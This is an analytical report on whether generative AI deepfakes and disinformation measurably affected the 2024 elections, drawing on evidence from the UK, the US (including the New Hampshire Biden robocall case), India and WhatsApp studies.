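# How the 2024 elections tested predictions about AI persuasion

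## What did experts predict for the 2024 elections?

A record number of people could vote in 2024. Harvard's Ash Center, in *AI and the 2024 Elections* (2024), counted scheduled elections in at least 64 countries, home to about 49% of the world's population. Estimates of the number of voters differ because they cover different periods and types of election. Roughly two billion people could vote in national elections in 2024. The World Economic Forum, in *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), expected close to three billion people to vote over two years, and a separate article from the Forum (2024) put the total for national and municipal elections at nearly four billion.

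It was also the first such cycle after generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to instructions, became widely available. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google, Meta and smaller firms soon released their own systems. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) pointed out that the coming US presidential election would be the first in which a few clicks could produce a convincing fake within seconds. By then, many people had publicly predicted what would happen, and the 2024 elections tested those predictions.

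A deepfake is realistic AI-made audio, images or video of a person saying or doing something they did not. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, describe a cheap fake from India in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Somebody cut the word "not" out of a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, who then seemed to predict victory for the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

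Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort, often by a state, to shape opinion or behaviour. Microtargeting means sending different political messages to narrow groups or individuals based on data about them.

### The warnings

In July 2023 the Axios article *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* reported that many experts saw a rise in misinformation as nearly certain, and that AI would make it more abundant and more compelling. On 5 September Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, told the National Press Club in Washington that the world was facing a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and would know by the end of 2024 whether democracy "lives or dies", the US broadcaster VOA reported. Ressa was mainly criticising social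 media platforms that compete for attention and reward falsehood, and she argued that generative AI was making this existing crisis worse. Sceptics have since quoted the Armageddon phrase as a forecast about generative AI.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune that fakes, such as footage of President Biden on the way to hospital or of bombings that never took place, could fool people days before an election. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, likened AI-enabled disinformation to an "atomic bomb", according to the Munich Security Conference. *The Warning Signs Are Flashing* (Jones, 2024), written in January for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, warned that generative AI could disrupt the November vote through "massive disinformation and disenfranchisement of voters".

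The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, published its own warning the same month, along with a survey of 1,490 experts from academia, business, government and civil society. The experts, surveyed between 4 September and 9 October 2023, rated misinformation and disinformation the most severe of 34 global risks over the next two years. They were also asked to choose up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and 53% chose AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, second only to extreme weather at 66%.

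The risk that experts ranked first over two years was false information of every kind, whatever tool produced it. The same experts ranked a separate item, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", 29th over that period. The Forum worried mainly that false information could destroy the perceived legitimacy of newly elected governments, rather than that it would change votes. It argued that this could lead to unrest, violence and, in extreme cases, the collapse of a state. Counting deepfakes cannot show whether that happened. In the Forum's separate survey of business leaders, false information ranked as the top threat in India, but sixth in the United States, eleventh in the United Kingdom and eighteenth in Indonesia.

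AI researchers were worried too. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023 and asked 1,345 about eleven possible harms. About 86% thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 79% thought the same about the manipulation of large-scale public opinion. No other harm scored as high. People cite these figures in arguments about the 2024 elections, but the question covered the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether respondents considered an outcome likely or only disastrous. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, and people who build AI systems have no special knowledge of how voters decide.

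Public concern was widespread. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) reports a UK survey in which 87.4% of respondents were concerned about the effect of deepfakes on election results, including 54.7% who were very concerned. Slightly more were concerned that deepfakes could cause distrust in information (92.1%) or be used to create child sexual abuse material (94.3%). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which majorities of Americans across the political spectrum were highly concerned that AI would be used to create false information about candidates.

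Concern on this scale is hard to score as a forecast, because someone can be very worried about an outcome they give a one-in-twenty chance. To test the warnings, we need to know how experts expected AI to do the damage.

### Six predicted mechanisms

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, sorted the warnings into six arguments. They wrote as sceptics and after the votes, though most of their sources date from 2023 and 2024. Each argument describes a chain of events, and we can say what evidence from 2024 would have supported it.

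One prediction was that generative AI, by making text and images almost free to produce, would let propagandists flood the public with falsehoods and crowd out reliable information. Simon and Altay split this argument into three steps: AI has to increase the supply of false content more than that of reliable content, people have to see the extra material, and it has to affect them. Thousands of fake articles that nobody reads satisfy only the first step. The whole argument would have been supported if voters had seen clearly more false content than in earlier elections and AI had produced much of the increase.

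More people may believe a fake if they can't tell it from a real recording. Evidence for this would have been deepfakes that fooled people whom crude edits did not, or propagandists who gave up crude edits because deepfakes worked better. *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, pointed to last-minute fakes that deter people from voting or show an invented event that is hard to debunk. The most striking evidence would have been a fake of this kind followed by a shift in turnout or vote share with no other plausible cause.

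**Personalised content.** Some experts predicted that language models would make political messages more persuasive by tailoring them to individual voters. Campaigns could already divide voters by age or interests, but writing a separate message for each person cost too much. A language model removes most of that cost and can also infer personal details to use in the message. In experiments cited by Simon and Altay, OpenAI's GPT-4 and similar models guessed people's location and occupation from their public Reddit posts. Simon and Altay trace the argument's popularity to stories about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy whose voter targeting supposedly swayed the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. To confirm the prediction, researchers would have needed to find that campaigns or covert operators sent individually written messages on a large scale in 2024, and that these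 messages persuaded people more than a single generic message did.

**Chatbots as information sources.** Chatbots could mislead voters without anyone intending to deceive them, by giving wrong answers about how to register or what a party stands for that sound as confident as correct ones. Simon and Altay report that in February 2024 the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study put questions about the US election to five AI models and found that the answers were often inaccurate. Wrong answers matter only if people rely on them, however, and in a 2024 survey of six countries just 5% of respondents had used generative AI to get the latest news, although 24% had used it to get information of some kind. Strong support for this prediction would have been evidence that many people asked chatbots about the election and that some voters missed a deadline or misjudged a party because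 of the answers, neither of which a search for deepfakes would reveal.

**Doubt about what is real.** Once people know that any recording might be fake, they may stop believing genuine ones. Public figures can exploit this by dismissing real evidence as AI-made, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim during the US campaign that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, were fake, although thousands of people had seen the crowd. The case shows that people made such accusations. To support the broader argument, researchers would also need examples of politicians escaping the consequences of authentic evidence, or a measurable fall in trust in accurate reporting. Even then, the cause would be hard to isolate, since constant warnings about deepfakes could produce the same doubt as the deepfakes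 themselves.

**Relationships between people and AI.** People who come to treat a chatbot as a friend might accept political views from it that they would ignore in an advertisement. In May 2023, *Releasing AI into the wild 'like open-sourcing the Manhattan Project'* (Dancel, 2023) quoted Ressa making a similar point, that the new AI leads to "weaponising intimacy". Confirming this prediction would have required large numbers of voters to form lasting attachments to AI systems and drift politically towards whatever those systems favoured. The 2024 elections were early for such a test, and two of the three sources that Simon and Altay list for this argument date from 2025.

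### What the sceptics said beforehand

Before the 2024 elections, Brookings described two camps in *Misunderstood mechanics*. One expected a deluge of misinformation, while the other found the fears understandable but largely overblown. Both accepted that AI might lead to more misinformation, but they disagreed about whether the increase would have much effect.

In 2019 OpenAI held back the most capable versions of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because people might use them to generate misinformation. When Meta released its LLaMA model openly in 2023, several news outlets reported fears of a flood of misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued at the time that LLaMA would not cause one, recall both episodes and find no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion from either. These false alarms are a reason for caution about the next one, but a limited one, because the technology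 kept changing. LLaMA was far more powerful than GPT-2, and the tools of 2024 could also clone voices and produce realistic pictures.

The better argument was about distribution. In June 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) objected in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* that the debate put too much weight on malicious uses of AI. In their own summary, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they grant that disinformation is a serious problem but argue that generative AI only reduces costs for bad actors, without giving them new capabilities. False content was already cheap to produce. Distributing it was expensive, and a language model does nothing to lower that expense.

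The distribution argument is persuasive for adverts and spam, where someone has to pay or work for each view. It is weaker for fakes that people want to share, because users then distribute them themselves. Its strength therefore depends on whether AI makes content more shareable, which is again a question about quality.

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) took up that question and two others. On quantity, they argued that demand limits the consumption of misinformation far more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. Most of the consumption came from a small group of highly active people, who tended to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions and could already find all the falsehoods they wanted. On quality, they noted that Photoshop had made convincing fakes possible for decades,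 but propagandists often did not bother to make them. AI could also help reliable news outlets. Because reliable content is so much more common, they calculated, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it raised the appeal of reliable news for the overall effect to favor misinformation.

They doubted that personalisation would make much difference, because the measured effects of political advertising were small, whether or not it was targeted, and because language models at the time, they wrote, had no direct information about their users. The second reason was soon out of date. By 2025 Simon and Altay were describing ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as systems that remember each user's preferences. In 2023 the three authors had also set aside the possibility that chatbots might build relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it entirely speculative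 in a footnote.

The forecasters acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with rich and competitive media, and that they could not rule out a larger effect elsewhere. The evidence covered little of India and Indonesia, which had two of the largest electorates of 2024.

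## How much AI deception was found in the UK, European and US elections?

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It published three reports on AI and elections in May, September and November 2024.

The May report came out five weeks before the UK general election. Its main finding, given in *Ticking Time Bomb* (Stockwell and Babuta, 2024), was that CETaS had found AI-enabled interference in 19 of the 112 national elections it looked at. The 112 included elections "forthcoming in 2024", as *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (Horton, 2024) noted. Some coverage, including TechInformed's, instead described them as 112 elections since January 2023, which would mean that AI interfered in about one in six. The rate among elections already held was probably higher, because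 campaigns that had barely begun had little chance to produce a case.

In September, CETaS switched from counting elections to counting viral cases, which are items or incidents of AI-enabled deception that spread widely online. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that CETaS confirmed 16 such cases in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined.

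Most of the viral fakes in the UK came from members of the public. They showed candidates making controversial statements they had never made, and many of the creators said they were joking or trolling, as CETaS staff recounted in The Strategist's *AI disinformation*. Foreign operators also used AI, with less success. One operation, CopyCop, had strong links to a Russian-affiliated network and aimed to weaken British support for military aid to Ukraine. Its operators used chatbots to rewrite real news stories with a new slant. Few readers engaged with the articles, many of which still contained the prompts, although Russian media influencers passed some on to tens of thousands of users. CETaS judged that older kinds of automation played a bigger part than generative AI. Bot accounts posted thousands of fake comments to make a position look popular, and most of them used no AI-generated material.

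CETaS's November report covered the US presidential election and found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation, according to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. Smears were the most common kind. One video showed Kamala Harris making derogatory remarks about Donald Trump, and another made a Secret Service agent appear to smirk during the attempt on Trump's life. Other fakes showed Taylor Swift and Martin Luther King endorsing Trump. Networks tied to Russia and Iran invented US news outlets, some with hired actors as presenters and others with AI-generated ones. Accounts linked to China posted polls on campaign issues and collected demographic details about the Americans who answered, which could help target later messages.

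CETaS found no measurable impact from AI deception on the US result. In *Lessons Learned*, Stockwell (2025) called this reassuring but added that researchers urgently needed better access to social media platforms' data to assess the most serious attempts to target voters.

### How researchers collected the cases

CETaS relied on public reports and news articles. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the centre had "closely monitored open-source literature" during the UK campaign. The UK examples in that submission come mainly from news organisations such as the BBC, Channel 4 News and Australia's ABC. A count of this kind includes a fake only if it spread, somebody recognised it as AI-made, and somebody published the discovery.

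The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) built its own list of incidents from media reports. It acknowledged in its *AI Democracy Initiative* that this method favours large, publicised cases and probably misses smaller ones, especially those that appear only on social media. Journalists may never see a fake that circulates in a private messaging group, and a very good fake may fool them. AI-written text is particularly easy to miss. CopyCop's articles were recognisable because they still contained prompts, which a more careful operator would have deleted.

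Stockwell warned that local contests are also vulnerable, because fewer fact-checkers and security officials watch them and voters may be more open-minded about the candidates. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes several uses of AI in smaller US races, including a political action committee's deepfake attack advert and deceptively altered images created by a candidate for governor. Brookings saw little sign of widespread AI deception in the general election, but based this judgement on what it called "glimpses".

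Other organisations compiled longer lists. WIRED magazine collected 78 cases of AI use in 2024 elections around the world. *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a US think tank, counted 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. It also found a significant deepfake campaign in 39% of the elections held since autumn 2023, more than twice the share suggested by CETaS's 19 in 112. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), analysed 215 incidents across 50 countries.

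Some of these differences arise because the lists had different rules for inclusion. The German Marshall Fund began its list on 1 September 2023, in time for Slovakia's election that month, and counted deepfakes, while WIRED also included chatbot errors and openly artificial campaign material. Kapoor and Narayanan, who analysed the WIRED cases for the Knight First Amendment Institute, consider 78 and 133 similar totals. They concede that the low number could mean either that deepfakes were a smaller problem than expected or that many entries are missing. Mistakes can also inflate a list. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED had recorded one video as AI-generated when its makers had hired an actor.

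Even if the largest list contained only a tenth of the real cases, the total would be about 2,150 across 50 countries, still far short of the predicted flood of widely shared fakes. The lists are much weaker evidence about AI-written articles, private messages or chatbot conversations, because these can reach many people without any single item going viral.

### Deepfakes and cheap fakes

For each of WIRED's 78 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan asked whether anyone intended to deceive and how much similar content would have cost without AI.

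The essay found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read typed messages to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve the material rather than to mislead. The essay originally said that most of the AI use was not deceptive, but the Institute later corrected this to half. The deceptive cases include four financial scams that used politicians' faces. Without those scams, 35 of 74 cases were deceptive.

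Kapoor and Narayanan coded cases by whether anyone intended to deceive, but voters can be misled without such intent. They classed chatbots' wrong answers to honest questions about the election as non-deceptive, while noting that such errors can still do harm.

They estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. Their spreadsheet, *WIRED data*, lists the substitutes. A voice actor charging $250 for an hour could have recorded the faked audio of Barack Obama that a Russian network promoted. Handing out T-shirts at a rally, at a cost of about $200, could have produced photographs of Taylor Swift fans supporting Trump. A content farm could have produced Iran's AI-written articles, with an editor charging $9 to $24 a page.

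These prices show that AI gave governments and funded campaigns little that they could not already afford. The argument is weaker for the people who made most of the UK's viral fakes. Someone who wants to mock a candidate in their spare time will not pay an impersonator $250, but may well use a free voice-cloning tool. At the spreadsheet's rates, a thousand edited pages would cost between $9,000 and $24,000, which is a small sum for a state but far more than a language model would cost.

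A more direct comparison comes from the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit that teaches people to judge news sources, which catalogued false claims about the US election. Shortly before the vote, when the project had collected more than 800 examples, News Literacy Project's *Experts* reported that about 44% used "tricks of context", also known as cheap fakes, and about 6% used AI. The first category was broad, covering quotations as well as pictures and video taken out of context.

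The final total was 941 items, and the News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* again put AI's share at 6%. In 147 of the items, people made a claim without offering any evidence, real or fake. The catalogue counts a video seen by millions the same as a post seen by thousands, so the seven-to-one ratio compares numbers of items rather than audiences. It also depends on fact-checkers recognising AI, though they would have had to miss a great many AI fakes to close the gap.

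### Who shared the fakes, and who saw them

Stockwell gave the committee two main reasons why AI had not meaningfully changed results in 2024. There was little AI-made content compared with other false claims, such as those made by politicians and influencers. The people who consumed deepfakes also often already agreed with the message, so the fakes hardened partisan divisions instead of winning over undecided voters.

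There is less evidence for the second reason. For its US report, CETaS commissioned an analysis of how three prominent deepfakes spread, and Gilbert + Tobin summarise the results. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Harris all belonged to well-known Americans with right-leaning views who had shared misleading content before. None showed signs of being a bot. The video's spread peaked after Elon Musk, who owns X and had publicly backed Trump, reposted it.

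The video of the smirking Secret Service agent spread differently. Three of its ten most influential sharers were US news providers, and a fourth was a fact-checking organisation. They identified it as a fake, but they also showed it to people who might otherwise never have seen it. At least four of the ten therefore shared the video for reasons other than believing or liking it.

The tracking shows that committed partisans helped make one of the videos famous, but not who watched it. People who share political posts are a small and unusually engaged part of the audience, and someone with weak political views can see a clip, half believe it and scroll on without leaving a public trace. TechInformed reports that some fake audio clips of Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, drew 1.5 million views. Researchers would need the platforms' records of who saw the clips, and a measure of opinion before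 and after, to find out how many of those listeners were undecided and whether any changed their minds. CETaS concluded only that the US fakes "more likely consolidated pre-existing beliefs" than swayed large numbers of undecided voters.

Stronger beliefs can also affect a result. If a supporter who would have stayed at home votes after watching a video that makes the other side look contemptible, the margin changes by one vote, compared with two when a voter switches sides.

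### What "no measurable impact" means

The phrase means that nobody detected an effect in the available data. How reassuring that is depends on how large an effect would have to be for anyone to notice it.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one million people vote and 5% of them see a fake. Among those 50,000 people, a net 2% switch from candidate A to candidate B, which comes to 1,000 voters. A's share falls by 0.1 percentage points and B's rises by 0.1, so the margin between them moves by 0.2 points, or 2,000 votes. In general:

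change in margin = 2 × share of voters who see the item × net share of those who switch

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points on each candidate's share. Reducing that to 0.1 points would require polling nearly a million people. An ordinary poll therefore couldn't detect the 0.1-point change, but the fake would have decided the election if candidate B won by fewer than 2,000 votes.

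The same formula shows why a large effect is unlikely. To move the margin by two points, a fake that converts a net 2% of its viewers would have to reach half of all voters. A fake seen by 5% of voters would have to convert a fifth of them. With 16 viral cases in the whole UK campaign, neither is plausible for a typical item. CETaS's findings are good evidence against a shift of several points, but they don't show whether there was a shift of a few tenths of a point.

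For its May report, CETaS compared election results with earlier polls and found no clear evidence of a significant difference, according to TechInformed. This test could reveal a large, late swing, but ordinary polling errors, which are often a point or more, would hide a small effect. The test could also miss the effect of an early fake entirely. If a fake changed opinions two months before the vote, the final polls and the result would both include the change.

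Asking voters whether deepfakes influenced them is unreliable, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds. Gilbert + Tobin mention a survey in which 48% of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, but a voter who feels influenced may only have grown more certain of an earlier choice. *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that no established framework exists for measuring the impact of foreign operations.

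In December 2024, after the last of the three CETaS reports, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. The Canadian AI research consortium IVADO (2025) attributes the annulment to Russian interference, citing a report by Romania's Foreign Intelligence Service. IVADO says Russia spread far-right propaganda and AI-generated content through a large network of channels and AI-generated accounts, and was presumably also behind some 85,000 cyberattacks on the electoral authority.

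The case shows that an influence operation that includes AI can contribute to a political crisis, but not how many votes the AI-generated material changed or whether the operation would have failed without it. AI was one part of a campaign that also used ordinary propaganda and hacking, and a court can annul an election without estimating the effect of any single part. Stockwell told the committee in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence of a meaningful impact on results "across 2024", but the two CETaS reports cited for that statement predate the annulment.

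### Harms other than changed votes

CETaS also recorded harm that did not depend on changing votes. During the UK campaign, people made deepfake pornography of female politicians. Stockwell told the committee that many of those targeted said they felt distressed or "sick", and that further cases could discourage women from standing for office. Unlike the documented distress, the effect on future candidates is a forecast. Testing it would mean tracking who decides to stand, and why, over several elections.

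Some voters could not tell whether election material was real. Carter reports that people in the UK and Europe mistook legitimate political content for AI output. In the US, a false claim spread that President Biden's televised address on leaving the race was fake because his skin colour looked unnatural. Trump wrongly dismissed a montage of his real gaffes as AI-generated, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* reports that people used the same excuse to reject a genuine photograph of Trump-supporting relatives of Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate. These examples show that such confusion occurred, but comments under posts cannot show how common it was or whether trust fell over the year.

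In one UK case, which involved no deepfake, social media users decided that a Reform UK candidate did not exist because the candidate's profile picture looked as if it had been edited with AI. The candidate was real but still received online abuse. Stockwell partly blamed exaggerated talk about AI threats to elections, which had made the conspiracy theory easier to believe.

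## What did AI do in New Hampshire, India and Indonesia?

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's Democrats got a recorded phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (NBC News, 2024) described the call as the first known malicious use of a deepfake in an American political campaign. It was close to the last-minute fake that Brookings had warned about. In India and Indonesia, politicians commissioned much of the best-known AI material themselves, often openly.

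### The fake Biden call

A primary is a vote in which a party's supporters choose its candidate. For 2024, the Democratic National Committee took away New Hampshire's traditional early primary date. The state voted early anyway, and Biden stayed off the ballot, so local supporters ran a campaign asking people to write in his name.

Steve Kramer, a consultant who specialised in voter turnout, wrote a script asking voters to stay away from the polls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, later reconstructed the scheme from emails, texts and interviews in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). On a Friday, Kramer asked a telemarketing firm, Voice Broadcasting, to send a robocall to roughly 25,000 numbers that Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed the script to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI voice software, and by 10:13 he had two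 versions of the recording.

The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician. Carpenter told NBC News the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 on ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator. He received $150 for it, and said he had believed the campaigns had authorised the voices Kramer asked him to imitate.

Kramer wanted the calls to show a New Hampshire number, because people are more likely to answer a local one. He searched campaign finance records and picked the mobile number of a former state Democratic chair who was treasurer of the group behind the Biden write-in effort. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls to a list of likely Democratic voters, the last at 7:12 p.m.

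That is the most reliable figure for the call's reach, though it counts calls rather than listeners. Early official estimates ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 people, and Kramer told investigators that he had sent it to 5,000. The system also left the message on answering machines, so nobody knows how many people heard it to the end.

The spoofed number exposed the scheme within minutes. The former chair took a call from a confused recipient at about 6:17 p.m. and had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers by 8 p.m. When the former chair called one of them back, a woman answered and said she had received a call from President Biden. The former chair reported the calls to the state attorney general on Monday morning. The attorney general's office, the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024), warned the public the same day that the voice appeared to be artificial.

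Finding the culprit took a month. Kramer had assured Carpenter that nobody could trace a call with a false number, but an industry group that tracks illegal robocalls traced the calls to Lingo Telecom, which had put them onto the phone network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, whose client was Kramer. Carpenter went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

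Kramer said he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI. Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, reported Kramer's estimate that $500 of spending had bought $5 million worth of media coverage. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, but said he acted alone, and NBC News found no evidence that the Phillips campaign directed him. His conduct at the time fits poorly with his claim that he meant to warn the public. He texted Carpenter "Shhhhhhh" with a link to the first news report, and Carpenter says Kramer asked him to delete their emails.

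### What the law punished

On 8 February, before Kramer had confessed, the FCC ruled that AI voices count as "artificial or prerecorded" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. As the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), calls using them remain legal but face the same restrictions as other recorded calls, which generally include getting the recipient's consent first. Many headlines nevertheless called the ruling a ban.

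In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for transmitting a false caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. It started from $1,000 per call, doubled that because the conduct was deliberate and harmful, and multiplied the result by the 3,000 calls it had checked. The cloned voice helped to prove intent and counted towards the heavier penalty, but a human impersonator using the same false caller ID would have broken the same law. Lingo Telecom settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

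In May 2024 the New Hampshire Department of Justice announced 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate against Kramer, spread across four counties. When he went to trial in June 2025, he faced 11 of each. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll without the national party's approval. They added that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. The jury acquitted Kramer on every charge, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

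These defences depended on the primary's unusual status, so the verdict is a poor guide to how a jury would treat the same call before a general election. It is also little evidence of whether the call put anyone off voting.

But Kramer lost a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters, a non-partisan group that promotes voting, and three voters who had received the call. He never responded to the suit, so the judges treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each voter: $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under two state election laws, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. On 21 November 2025 the court entered judgment for the plaintiffs and barred Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. He told reporters that he would pay neither the $22,500 total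 nor the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

The League called the judgment a critical precedent, but it is a weak one because nobody argued the other side at the end. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that forbids intimidating voters. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about that.

### Did it keep anyone at home?

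Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how the New Hampshire robocall affected turnout. The FCC needed to show only that Kramer meant to deceive, not that anyone acted on the message, and the voting rights claim covered attempts. All three voters in the civil suit recognised the call as a fake and voted, but people who join a lawsuit are unlikely to be representative of everyone who heard it.

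Kramer cited Biden's easy win as evidence that he had not suppressed turnout. Biden received 77,051 write-in votes to Phillips's 23,977 (Steinhauser, 2024, *On the trail*). That lead was more than five times the number of calls, so the calls could not have changed the winner even if each had kept a Biden voter at home, but they could still have kept some people from voting.

Total turnout can't show whether the call deterred voters either. Democrats cast 121,152 ballots, when the secretary of state had predicted 88,000, according to AllSides' *Voter turnout for New Hampshire primary exceeds secretary of state prediction* (2024). The prediction was off by about 33,000, so comparing it with actual turnout can't detect the loss of a few hundred votes. If the call had deterred 2% of the people who received those 9,581 calls, about 190 voters would have stayed home, or 0.16% of the ballots cast.

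A better test could have compared turnout among people on Kramer's calling list with turnout among similar Democrats who got no call. American states record who voted, though not for whom, and the list still existed when investigators obtained Kramer's emails. With about 9,600 people in each group and turnout near half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points. The comparison would probably have detected a two-point fall in turnout, but it would have missed a fall of half a point.

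### Would an impersonator have done as well?

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Kramer could have made the call about as easily without AI, because a voice impersonator could have supplied the single fixed recording it used. The prices support their argument, since AI cut the production cost to a dollar but Kramer still paid $150, which would have covered much of a voice actor's fee for an hour. The calling list, false number and dialling equipment did not involve generative AI.

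AI let Kramer get the recording quickly and gave him a wider choice of people to make it. Carpenter, a magician, delivered it a little over an hour after Kramer sent him the script on a Saturday morning. A convincing Biden impressionist would have been harder to find at short notice, and might have asked why the president wanted Democrats to stay at home. But Carpenter thought the work was authorised, and an impressionist could have believed the same. Kramer was a determined consultant with decades in politics and would probably have managed without AI, though a teenager with a grudge might not have.

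Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted the call's power, but they overstated what listeners had to believe. They argued that it worked only if people thought the president was personally phoning them, when a listener only had to believe that Biden had recorded a message, as the woman who spoke to the former chair seems to have done. Politicians record robocalls all the time, and Kramer had worked on one that used Phillips's real voice.

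The argument holds for a fixed recording sent once, but it would not cover a cloned voice that answers questions or greets each voter by name. Indian campaigns were already using cloned voices to greet voters by name.

### India: translations, calls and revived politicians

About 970 million people could vote in India's general election, held in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024. More than half of Indians have a first language other than Hindi, so AI translation was useful to parties. In December 2023 Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke in Hindi at an event in Varanasi while Bhashini, a government AI tool, translated the speech into Tamil for part of the audience. His party, the BJP, also published AI-dubbed versions of his speeches in several regional languages.

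Indian campaigns used cloned voices for phone calls on a much larger scale than Kramer did. *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes* (Christopher and Bansal, WIRED, 2024) reported more than 50 million AI voice-clone calls in the two months before voting began, over 5,000 times the number in New Hampshire. The figure came from a large business messaging operator, which had an interest in making the market look big, and it does not show how many people stayed on the line.

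Many of these calls greeted voters by name in a local politician's voice. This personalisation was limited. The experts who warned of tailored propaganda were worried about arguments fitted to each person's beliefs, whereas a name and a familiar language mostly make a standard message feel more personal. That may be useful to a candidate, but the number of calls doesn't show that they won votes.

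AI videos showed some dead politicians campaigning. In January 2024, a video of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, played at a public event and praised the leadership of his son, M. K. Stalin, who was then chief minister. Everyone present knew that Karunanidhi was dead, so the video deceived nobody about how it was made, but he had never said those words and could not object to them.

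*Indian election was awash in deepfakes* (Shukla and Schneier, 2024) gives an estimate of $50 million for the parties' spending on authorised AI content. The Centre for Media Studies in Delhi put spending on the whole election at about 1.35 trillion rupees, or some $16 billion. By these rough figures, AI's share was about 0.3%. Because AI content is cheap, a small share of the budget could still pay for a large share of the messages.

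Unauthorised fakes circulated too. In April two videos appeared to show the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Modi and backing the opposition Congress party. Both actors disowned the videos, which Reuters reported were viewed more than half a million times within about a week. Even if every view came from a different voter, that is a tiny share of an electorate of 970 million. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that, across the election, people in India used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information.

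**What spread on WhatsApp.** Much political talk in India happens in private WhatsApp groups, which journalists and fact-checkers cannot see. To study them, Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard asked users in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, to donate messages from their groups. In *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (2024), they examined 1,858 messages that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times", a tag it adds after a chain of at least five forwards. About 1% contained AI-generated content.

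This is better evidence than a list of news stories, because a fake could enter the sample without anyone first noticing and reporting it. But Garimella and Chauchard collected the messages from volunteers in one state in the second half of 2023, months before the general election. They could also have missed AI content good enough to pass as real. And because the study covered viral messages, it would have missed phone calls to individual voters, even if campaigns made 50 million of them.

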